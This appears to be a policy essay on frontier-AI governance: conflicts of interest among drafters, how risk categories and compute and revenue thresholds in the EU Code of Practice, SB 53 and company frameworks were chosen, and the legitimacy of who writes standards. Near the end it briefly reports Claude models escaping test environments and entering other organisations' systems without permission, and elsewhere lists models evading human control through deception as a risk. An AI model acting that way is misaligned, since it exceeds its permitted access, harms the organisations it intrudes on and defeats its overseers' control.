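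Epoch AI kept working with OpenAI, which also commissioned a harder set of problems called Tier 4. According to the *Epoch impact report 2025*, that set has 50 problems, 20 of them in a private holdout. The share held back rose from a sixth in the earlier set to two-fifths, though OpenAI sponsored both.

### Six asterisks in a Carnegie report

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a guide to implementing SB 53 in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) names 18 contributors, including five advisers, and marks six of them with notes about a change of employer:

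| Contributor | Affiliation during the work | Affiliation at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Chen | University of Oxford | California Office of Emergency Services |
| Stephen Clare | Independent | Coefficient Giving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Carnegie Endowment | Coefficient Giving |
| Marta Ziosi | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Ada Lovelace Institute |
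| Dean Ball (adviser) | Foundation for American Innovation | OpenAI |

SB 53 regulates Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports the law requires. Three of the six have also shaped other documents in this field. Cuéllar co-led the working group whose 2025 report influenced SB 53, Clare is a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, and Ziosi was a vice-chair of the Code of Practice.

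The field is evidently small enough that the same people can advise a state, draft EU rules and then join a company, a funder or a regulator. A third of the contributors had moved by the time the report appeared.

Readers can infer very little about the text from the notes. The notes don't give the date when anyone began talking to a new employer, so Cuéllar may have finished his work before Anthropic approached him. The report's recommendations also don't obviously favor the companies. It recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, both of which would mean more work for Anthropic and OpenAI.

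The report also supports trusting companies to design their own risk management, which a sceptic could say suits them better than detailed rules. Cuéllar's later move to Anthropic is a poor explanation for this, because his working group had already recommended that approach in 2025. Finding out whether the job affected the report would require comparing drafts from before and after the first conversation about the job.

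The notes also leave out some earlier ties. Mark Ghilarducci, an adviser whom the report lists without an affiliation, used to run the Office of Emergency Services. His experience is a good reason to ask for his advice, but readers might also want to know about it.

### Government as an affiliation

Independence tests mostly cover ties to companies, but governments have interests too. A government may want its AI industry to beat China's, or want to get through an election without bad news about AI. A government tester takes no company money but still has an employer with a stake in the results.

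In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two anonymous former officials, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The centre was already vulnerable because its director had lost the job in April, within days of getting it, and his replacement had resigned a few months later.

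Others argue that closeness to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument for an agency with such a small budget, because it can't protect anyone with tests it can't afford to run. But the White House could provide that money without supervising the centre's findings. Informal reporting also makes interference harder to detect, since it may leave no record of who asked for a change.

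There is no public evidence that the White House has altered a finding. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its research. If the centre published its results on a fixed schedule, outsiders would at least notice a gap.

OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that wanted weak oversight would not obviously do this, though such a company might prefer one federal tester with voluntary agreements to a growing number of state laws.

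METR also receives government money. The UK AI Security Institute is one of its funders, and METR has a contract with the AI Office that covers methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. This money makes METR less dependent on AI companies, but it also gives METR a reason to be tactful if it ever has to judge either body's methods.

### What counts as capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), say an industry captures regulation when it deliberately and repeatedly steers that regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. By this definition, anyone who alleges capture has to show that companies tried to influence the text, that it changed because of them, and that the public is worse off.

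Other writers define capture more loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, for whom capture is any process through which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, a consumer group that wins a safety clause might have captured the standard.

The strict definition of capture excludes some real problems. If the White House suppressed a CAISI finding because companies had lobbied it to, that could be capture. If it did so to avoid embarrassment before an election, that would be political control, though the public would be just as badly informed.

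The suspicions about particular texts do not establish capture. The push for ISO/IEC 42001 failed, and nobody has shown that companies got the performance indicators removed from the Code of Practice or that the Code is worse without them.

Most research on capture in AI policy examines how it might happen. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study of industry influence in the United States. The channels that the experts mentioned most often were:

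| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, and about rules that emphasize some goals at the expense of others. The study is useful for deciding where to look, but it records what 17 people believed, so it can't establish how often these channels work or whether any of them changed a particular rule.

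*Law Proofing the Future* gives three theoretical reasons to expect capture in AI: rapid innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's superior knowledge. Officials who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant companies, which have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees that capture need not involve corruption. But it argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens could also try to sway a regulator.

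Affiliation alone is weak evidence of capture because it is so common. Suppose there is a 20% chance that companies captured a certain standard. If people with company ties helped write 95% of captured standards and 90% of sound ones, finding such a person on the committee raises the chance only to 21%. If wording a company had asked for appears in 60% of captured standards and 20% of sound ones, finding that wording raises the chance from 20% to 43%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a standard's wording is better evidence of capture than its committee members' affiliations.

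A drafter's affiliations can also influence them in unexpected ways. Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes the kind of outside audit that his former employer, OpenAI, would have to undergo. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that his co-authors on a paper about such audits came from 27 other institutions, including Apollo Research. Apollo sells evaluations, so it might benefit more than OpenAI from compulsory audits.

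Political scientists have better ways to test for influence. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared the changes requested in almost 1,700 comments on proposed US federal rules with the changes agencies made in the final rules. Agencies tended to move towards what business commenters wanted and showed no similar response to others. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how public comments on AI introduce evidence to regulators.

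Researchers could make the same comparison for the Code of Practice if they had the written comments and the workshop minutes. The AI Office promised to share the minutes, so hundreds of participants from outside the companies may already have them.

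## How the risk categories and thresholds were chosen

If drafters' affiliations shape a document, its list of risks should reflect them. A company employee might rather write about a future model that helps terrorists than about bias in the chatbot the company already sells, because people harmed by the chatbot could use the document against the company. Several groups with different members have now written such lists, and comparing them provides at least a crude test of this suspicion.

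### Four dangers from 2023

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave four examples of abilities that could make a model dangerous enough to regulate:

- letting a non-expert design and make biological or chemical weapons
- producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader
- carrying out cyberattacks that cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception

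Two years later, the final Code of Practice required every signatory to assess almost exactly these four dangers.

The paper has 24 authors. Eight list an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab, and a ninth worked on it as an OpenAI contractor. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The authors warned that rules informed by private-sector expertise could be biased towards industry.

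The paper's definition of frontier AI already narrowed the list of risks. It covers models that could pose severe risks to public safety, which leaves out a model that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants. The paper said governments should urgently address the risks of current systems too, but through other policies.

The paper's influence is clearest in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The paper describes a model "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order, as quoted by the US government agency NTIA, refers to "the evasion of human control" and follows this with nearly the same words about deception. Both texts also describe non-experts who "design" and "synthesize" weapons. It seems more likely that the order's drafters had read the paper, or worked with people who had, than that both texts copied a third.

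The order left out disinformation. Its reporting duties for AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a national defence law, and staff at the think tank CNAS (2023) described the three remaining dangers as national security risks. The order covered discrimination at length in other sections.

The paper's influence on the Code is less certain. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the Code, but not in the group on identifying risks. By late 2024 the four dangers were also common in the literature that all the drafters knew.

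In the table below, "yes" means the document names the risk as one to assess or manage. TC260 is China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, and its framework covers all kinds of AI.

| Date | Document | Drafters | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Manipulation | Discrimination and other rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Companies, universities, think tanks | Biological, chemical | Yes | Yes | Disinformation | No |
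| October 2023 | US executive order's definition of dangerous models | White House | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only in other sections |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's framework | Company | Yes | Yes | Autonomy | Persuasion | No |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's framework | Company | Biological | Yes | Autonomy | No | No |
| September 2024 | TC260's framework | Chinese standards committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
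| October 2024 | Anthropic's policy, second version | Company | Yes | Under study | Automated AI research | No | No |
| November 2024 | Code, first draft | Appointed experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Discrimination |
| December 2024 | Code, second draft | Same experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Illegal discrimination |
| March 2025 | Code, third draft | Same experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Optional |
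| April 2025 | OpenAI's revised framework | Company | Biological, chemical | Yes | AI self-improvement | Dropped | No |
| June 2025 | Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy | Companies' association | Yes | Yes | Autonomy | No | No |
| July 2025 | Code, final text | Same experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Companies must consider them |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's revised framework | Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Added | No |
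| September 2025 | SB 53 | California legislature | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Weapons, cyberattack and some form of loss of control appear in nearly every row, whoever the drafters were. Manipulation and discrimination appear in only some rows, so they are more useful for working out why drafters choose one risk over another.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic: cyberattack, weapons, loss of control, manipulation, the automation of AI research and large-scale illegal discrimination.

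Some participants already thought this list leaned too far towards speculative dangers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, complained that it favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over rights risks for which there was evidence (CDT, 2024). Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, likewise warned in its comment *EU AI Act* that risks with more recent evidence behind them would get too few resources.

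The second draft listed five risks, because the drafters folded automated AI research into loss of human oversight. They kept discrimination but limited it to harm caused by a model's own tendencies, excluding deliberate misuse. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that participants sent 336 written submissions on this version.

The drafters then moved discrimination to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains in its notes that the compulsory list focuses on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. It describes the other risks as serious but better addressed through other parts of the AI Act and laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

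They base their legal argument on Article 3 of the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Old, weak models can discriminate too, so on this reading discrimination isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes this reading. It points to Recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text, which names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that these models could pose. It argues that a widely used model can do more damage because so many products depend on it, even if its bias is not new. It also cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers, which suggests that some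 discrimination grows with capability.

Both sides have a reasonable argument because the Act is inconsistent. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) traces most of Recital 110 to a G7 code of conduct for AI developers, so the recital is a broad international list attached to a narrower legal definition. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't override its articles, which favours the drafters. But the definition also refers to effects on fundamental rights, so the drafters didn't have to read it as narrowly as they did.

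Their claim that other laws cover these risks is weaker. As CDT explains, the main duties in the platform law apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a company can sell a powerful model without running such a service. The Act's rules for high-risk systems don't cover every product built on such a model. CDT also points out that the Commission may write its own rules when a standard doesn't adequately address fundamental rights, and finds it odd that a code could have the same flaw without consequence.

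The drafters also had a more practical reason. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from 16 organisations and individuals, quotes them as wanting to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a type of framework that "many companies are already using". The signatories replied that almost none of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights. This is the best evidence that companies shaped the list, but their influence came through their published documents and didn't depend on their employing any of the drafters.

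On 25 March 2025, current and former politicians who had negotiated the Act also objected, in a letter to Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. They argued that the drafters had confused the test for classifying a model as risky with the list of risks that its developer must then assess. The lead signatory, Brando Benifei of the European Parliament, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the change. Lawmakers' later accounts of their intent don't bind a court, but the Commission couldn't easily ignore them if it wanted the Parliament's support.

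The objectors overlapped about as much as the drafters did. Laura Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European office, which signed the civil society letter. Her co-author David Evan Harris also signed it, and their co-author Laura Caroli had advised Benifei for ten years. Other objectors came from outside this circle, such as CAIDP, a policy research group that belonged to three of the four working groups, and Hugging Face, which renewed its complaint.

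In July 2025 the drafters restored part of what they had removed. In the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, companies must always assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. They must also list other possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material, and decide which of the listed risks are systemic.

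Suppose a company finds that its new model gives worse career advice to people who write in a regional dialect. The company has to consider this as a possible risk to non-discrimination and then ask, among other things, whether the problem is specific to high-impact capabilities. If its older models had the same problem, the company could conclude that the risk isn't systemic, and the Code wouldn't require it to set risk tiers or bring in outside evaluators. That conclusion would be much harder to defend if the problem had grown with each generation of models.

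Benifei and his colleague Michael McNamara welcomed the final Code as a "compromise", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Benifei and McNamara welcome “first level of protection”*. The change between March and July shows that people outside the companies could get the text changed, though they could not fully restore the first draft.

### Which way influence ran on manipulation

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had persuasion as one of its four risk categories. Three OpenAI employees, not counting a fourth contributor who also had a university post, helped write the 2023 paper that listed personalised disinformation as a danger. OpenAI may have taken the idea from them, but disinformation was a common worry at the time, with elections due in many countries.

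The Code's drafters included manipulation from the start and then kept narrowing it:

| Version | What the category covered |
|---|---|
| First draft | Large-scale persuasion, disinformation and misinformation, even the "oversimplification of knowledge" |
| Second draft | Large-scale manipulation that endangers fundamental rights or democratic values, such as election interference |
| Third draft | Targeted distortion of people's behaviour that causes significant harm on a large scale |
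| Final text | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

The wording of the third draft suggests one reason why manipulation was kept as a risk category and discrimination wasn't. The drafters tied manipulation to the Commission's guidelines on banned AI practices, which cover subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques. They also described it as something a model becomes able to do, particularly over a long conversation, so it fitted their reading of "high-impact capabilities". Discrimination, by contrast, appears elsewhere in the Code as a model "propensity", or tendency.

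OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework on 15 April 2025, five weeks after the third draft came out. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Under its new criteria, a risk belonged in the framework only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. A slow shift in public opinion would be hard to measure and unlikely to meet the last criterion.

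The Code's drafters kept manipulation as a risk category even though OpenAI had removed it from its own framework and Google DeepMind and Anthropic had no such category at the time. This suggests that the drafters were not simply copying company practice. OpenAI later signed the Code, so it has to assess manipulation risk after all.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, about two months after Google agreed to sign the Code. Its description resembles the Code's, with references to beliefs, high-stakes contexts and repeated interactions with a model. The Code requires signatories to set measurable tiers for each of the four compulsory risks, so Google had a legal reason to write such a threshold.

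The order of events therefore suggests that the Code influenced Google's framework. But Google DeepMind's researchers had tested models for persuasion and published work on manipulation in 2024, and the Code's drafters met developers in workshops, so Google's researchers could have influenced the Code first. OpenAI's case is clearer because its decision had no visible effect on the Code.

### Where the compute lines came from

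Regulators wanted a number that a developer could calculate before training a model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested computing power and offered 10²⁶ operations as an example. They liked this measure because it is simple and objective, and because a company that can afford that much computing can probably also afford to comply. They warned that better training methods would let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing, and suggested lowering the threshold over time to compensate. They made no firm recommendation.

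The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same number. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but two later state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also used 10²⁶.

The EU settled on its threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the final negotiations on the AI Act in December 2023. The Commission explained at the time that this would capture the most advanced models, namely GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold in the American executive order was ten times higher and probably covered no model on sale when the order appeared. The EU wanted to regulate the leading existing models, while the American order was mainly meant for the next generation.

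The paper had many company authors, and the threshold it proposed exempted everything those companies were then selling. A sceptic could attribute this to the authors' affiliations. It is also consistent with their stated view that no existing model appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and the threshold alone isn't enough to tell which reason mattered more.

A real model shows what the gap between the lines means. Developers often estimate training computation with the rule

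C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

If a company released a new model of this size today, the EU would presume that it posed a systemic risk. The company would have to notify the Commission and meet the extra duties in Article 55, unless it persuaded the Commission that the model was an exception. In California, the same model is well below the threshold for a "frontier model". SB 53 also counts computing used for later fine-tuning, so a further 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning would take the model over the threshold.

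Neither threshold tracks danger closely. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1, which rivalled some of the most advanced models of early 2025, would fall below even the EU's threshold by its maker's figures. The Commission could still classify such a model by other criteria, such as its number of users. The EU's threshold could also cover too many models. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the Code, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs said they wrote the safety chapter for only 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one.

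The National Security Agency's threshold for "covered frontier models" depends on what a model can do, so it should track danger better than a count of operations would. But a developer can't calculate in advance whether a model will meet it.

### Why $500 million

SB 1047 had set thresholds for both training cost, at $100 million, and computing power. Early versions of SB 53 relied on computing power alone, and legislators added a $500 million revenue test shortly before they passed the bill in September 2025. New York replaced its own $100 million test of computing costs with the same $500 million revenue figure.

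The revenue test measures a company's ability to pay. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, five times as many as in the Llama example. SB 53 wouldn't require the start-up to have a safety framework, even though its model could be as dangerous as one from a company with twice the revenue.

There is no published calculation behind the figure. It looks like a political settlement, since it is a round number that spares start-ups and still covers the largest developers. It also answered a common complaint that safety laws would crush small firms. The largest companies gained nothing obvious from it, since they were still covered while smaller rivals were exempt.

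### Four explanations

Affiliation is only one possible reason for these choices. Drafters may also pick the risks with the best evidence or the ones they know how to measure, or they may settle on whatever the law and politics allow. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | Company drafters omit harms their products already cause; a list stays stable while its drafters stay the same | No company framework in the table covers discrimination | The Code's drafters included discrimination and then removed it; SB 53 omits it too |
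| Strength of evidence | Documented harms come before speculative ones | Nearly every list has cyberattack | Loss of control appears far more often than discrimination |
| Ease of measurement | Risks with established tests stay and others go | OpenAI dropped persuasion | The Code kept manipulation and demoted discrimination |
| Legal or political compromise | Lists change with a law's purpose or with political pressure | The Code's last two changes; the security focus of US orders | Companies' differing choices before any law applied to them |

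Strength of evidence is the worst explanation for which risks made the lists. In 2023 even Anderljung and colleagues thought it unclear whether models would learn to deceive their users, while researchers had documented biased models for years. The evidence on loss of control has improved since then, but the lists already included that risk. Drafters were more likely thinking of severity than of evidence. If a drafter thinks a risk could kill millions, even a small probability may seem to justify listing it.

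In the second draft, the Code's drafters explained that they had considered whether a developer could assess a risk and whether anyone had shown how to do it. The list they made with those criteria included discrimination. They removed both discrimination and the criteria from the next draft, so difficulty of measurement is a poor explanation for why they dropped discrimination.

Legal or political compromise is the explanation that fits the most cases, partly because almost any change to a text can look like a compromise afterwards. It is strongest for the Code, where the drafters gave a legal reason in March 2025 and partly reversed the change after lawmakers objected. It is weakest where nobody has published a reason, as with the revenue threshold.

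### Comparing the groups

The Code comes closest here to a controlled test, because the same nine people led the work on its safety rules throughout. Their compulsory list shrank from six risks to five to four within four months. Their jobs can't explain that change, because those jobs stayed much the same, but their backgrounds might explain why weapons and loss of control were on the list from the beginning.

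Yoshua Bengio worked on both the Code and the International AI Safety Report, but the two treated bias and privacy differently. The Report's first edition covered these risks less than two months before the Code's drafters made them optional. The Report had to survey the risks of general-purpose AI for governments, while the Code had to interpret a legal definition, and this difference in task seems to have mattered more than Bengio's involvement in both.

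Some of those who worried about extreme risks did not want to drop the other risks. The Future Society and the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, which both work on the risks of advanced AI, signed *Civil society's urgent warning*.

California's SB 53 covers the same three broad dangers as the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy, although the legislators behind it weren't company employees. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That definition excludes most discrimination, which usually harms people one at a time. The legislators may have copied the companies' priorities, but they may also have wanted a narrow bill that the governor would sign after vetoing an earlier one.

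TC260's broad list is consistent with the affiliation theory, since a state-led committee produced it, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of who wrote the list. Chinese companies and research institutes helped with the framework. It covers AI of every kind, so the committee had no reason to confine itself to frontier models. China's government also has its own interest in controlling what people read, which could explain the attention to manipulation.

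The number of cases is also very small. Of the eight lists compared here, four come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, and the other four are the US order's definition, SB 53, TC260's framework and the first draft of the Code. Only two of the eight include discrimination, and both are in the second group. If those two were distributed by chance, there would be a 21% probability of both falling in that group. Even this figure overstates the evidence, because the Forum represents the three companies and many of the drafters had read each other's work.

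That shared reading may be the most important tie among the drafters. By the end of 2023, people at companies, universities and government offices were using much the same short list of risks, and later drafters mostly argued about what to add to it. To separate the influence of drafters' employers from that of their reading, researchers would need a group that knew the technology well but hadn't learned about its risks from this list. The Scientific Panel could have been one, but the Code's four categories were already in place when it began work.

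## Whether authority gained this way is legitimate

A standard has authority if people follow it, and it is legitimate if they have good reason to accept it even when they would have preferred a different one. Political scientists who study the European Union have worked on this distinction for decades, because the EU makes many binding rules that its voters influence only indirectly.

### Participation, process and results

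The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described two grounds of legitimacy in *Governing in Europe* (1999). A rule can be legitimate because the people it binds helped to make it, usually through elected representatives. Scharpf calls this input legitimacy, or government by the people. It can also be legitimate because it solves a problem people need solved, which he calls output legitimacy, or government for the people. An independent central bank relies mostly on output legitimacy, since nobody elects its governor.

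In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added to participation and results the process between them, which she calls throughput. It covers whether the process is effective, transparent and open to the people affected, and whether anyone is accountable for it. Schmidt argues that participation and results can partly make up for each other, so people may tolerate a body they have little say in if it does its job well. A good process can't make up for failure on both participation and results, but secrecy or favouritism can discredit a rule that people would otherwise accept.

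The documents on frontier AI meet different tests of legitimacy. An elected president ordered the White House's testing framework, but hardly anyone can read it. Companies' safety frameworks are public, though nobody outside the company voted on them. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in the case of JTC 21, but she did make suggestions, mostly about process.

Results are the hardest grounds for legitimacy to judge here. Most of these documents exist to prevent disasters that haven't happened, and a year without one could mean either that the standards work or that the danger was small. Drafters of AI standards have no record like the monthly inflation figures people can use to judge a central bank, so they have to rely more on who took part and how the process ran.

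### Should those who know the technology write the rules?

The case for letting developers draft has three premises:

1. Good rules for frontier AI need knowledge that few people outside the developers have.
2. Other drafters can't get enough of this knowledge by asking for it.
3. Developers will use what they know in the public's interest.

Outsiders know more than this argument assumes, especially about weapons. An aide to Senator Maria Cantwell told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that testing whether a model can design a biological weapon might call for national security expertise. Testing whether agents deceive their operators might suit an independent evaluator. Still, developers know the most about how their models are trained and used internally. In its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, even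 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants a federal regulator to set the standards, concedes that developers have the deepest technical expertise.

ARI answers that a regulator can take developers' input without letting them write the standards. The Code of Practice's chairs worked roughly this way. But a drafter who doesn't work with the technology may be slow to notice that a rule is out of date, and Brundage suggests that a private body such as the Frontier Model Forum could keep standards close to daily practice. This risk is a good reason to revise standards often, but it would favour private drafters only if a public body couldn't hire enough engineers to keep its standards current.

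The claim about motives is the weakest part of the argument. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI argues that people who might benefit from weak oversight can't write the rules that bind them. Developers can reply that an accident at one company would hurt all of them, and that they sometimes hold back a product at their own expense. For example, OpenAI delayed its Astra 6.1 model on 28 September 2026 because it hadn't met safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

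That episode is some evidence that a company will follow its own rule when doing so is costly. It is weaker evidence that a company will write a strict rule. OpenAI also announced the delay when public attention was high, a day before AI executives met the President to discuss safety. Expertise hasn't prevented accidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents.

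### Should accountable public bodies write them?

The rival argument is that these rules are public decisions, that people should be able to remove or overrule whoever makes such decisions, and that public bodies can do the work well enough.

A safety standard affects more people than the handful of developers it binds. A limit on radiation leaks binds only the operator of a power station, but it determines how much risk the neighbours live with. Similarly, a threshold for how much a model may help with a pathogen determines how much risk everyone lives with.

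A harder objection to answer is that public bodies can escape accountability too. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of the White House's model reviews or disclose who took part. In Congress, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed forums on AI in 2023. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that technology executives had extraordinary access to senators there and the Senate never released a comprehensive record.

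Voters can at least punish a government. In November 2026 they gave Democrats both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But an election is an imprecise way to correct a test threshold, so accountability has to come mainly from the process. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, time limits, understandable outcomes and someone who answers for them, from official discretion, which depends on relationships. She points out that US export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment.

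Competence is also in question, but Congress could pay for more of it. A House draft from June 2026 would give NIST's AI testing centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is $100 million a year, about ten times its present budget of about $10 million, though the centre would need time to build expertise with the money.

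### Is a flawed shared standard better than none?

People who disagree about who should write a standard may still agree that a mediocre common standard is worth having while the technology is changing quickly. Both companies and regulators can use this argument because it doesn't depend on who writes the standard.

| Premise | Best objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| No better standard will be ready soon | Three states already have laws, so the alternative isn't "none" | Those laws mostly enforce companies' own promises, so they set no common minimum |
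| Sharing a standard has benefits of its own | One rule for everyone also spreads its mistakes to everyone | A common minimum can leave states free to try stricter rules |
| A flawed standard does more good than harm | It can make a dangerous model look approved | Without it, people rely on claims that nobody has checked at all |
| Somebody can fix the flaws later | Companies build around the text and then resist changes | An expiry date forces lawmakers to look again |

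Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) describes a December 2026 debate in which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules are particularly costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, preferred to let states try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. If Congress could pass it, his proposal would keep most of the benefit of a shared standard without settling for a weak one.

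The most doubtful premise is that somebody can fix the flaws later. Fiefia objected to a federal proposal to suspend state laws for three years because "Three years is a lifetime in AI." By one estimate, METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that agents can complete, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in three years. An expiry date is useful only if it comes before the standard becomes irrelevant.

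### What happened when banks used their own risk models

Banking regulators have already tested versions of all three arguments. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of central bankers and supervisors, has no legal power of its own. Its standards bind banks because countries write them into law, and some AI documents gained authority in much the same way.

The committee's first accord, in 1988, required banks to have enough capital (broadly, the owners' money, which absorbs losses) to cover at least 8% of their loans after weighting them for risk:

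capital = 8% × risk weight × value of loans

Home loans generally had a weight of 50% and company loans 100%, so a loan to a failing company needed no more capital than a loan to a thriving one. Banks argued that they could measure their borrowers' risk more accurately. The second accord, in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate risk if their supervisor approved.

A bank with €100 million in home loans needed €4 million in capital under the first accord. After the change, it needed only €1.2 million if its model produced a risk weight of 15%.

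*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used German loan records and found that banks systematically understated risk when they used their own models, and did so more when they had more to gain. Large banks benefited at the expense of small ones. In 2013 the Basel Committee compared how 32 large banks rated the same borrowers. The differences between their models could move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10% to 8% or 12%.

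A regulator's approval of the models didn't solve the problem. Britain's financial regulator approved the mortgage lender Northern Rock's use of its own models in June 2007. The bank expected to need less capital, and in July it announced a 30% increase in its dividend. In September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. Northern Rock failed because it couldn't borrow, not because its mortgages went bad, so the models didn't cause the collapse. But a regulator with legal powers and full access had let the bank plan to hold less capital weeks before the crisis.

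The crude 1988 standard did better in some ways. The average capital ratio of major banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though pressure from investors may explain part of the increase. In 2017 the committee returned to the idea of a simple common rule, agreeing that the total from a bank's models couldn't fall below 72.5% of the total from the standard calculation. If the standard weight for the home loans above were 35%, this floor would raise the bank's requirement from €1.2 million to about €2 million. The correction came ten years after Northern Rock's collapse, and countries have phased it in slowly.

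Banking therefore counts against the claim that those who know most will write the best rules, at least where honesty costs them money. It also suggests that an accountable regulator needs both the right to approve what companies submit and a minimum that companies' own models can't undercut. The 1988 accord supports the case for a flawed shared standard, but the long wait for that minimum supports Fiefia's worry about fixing one.

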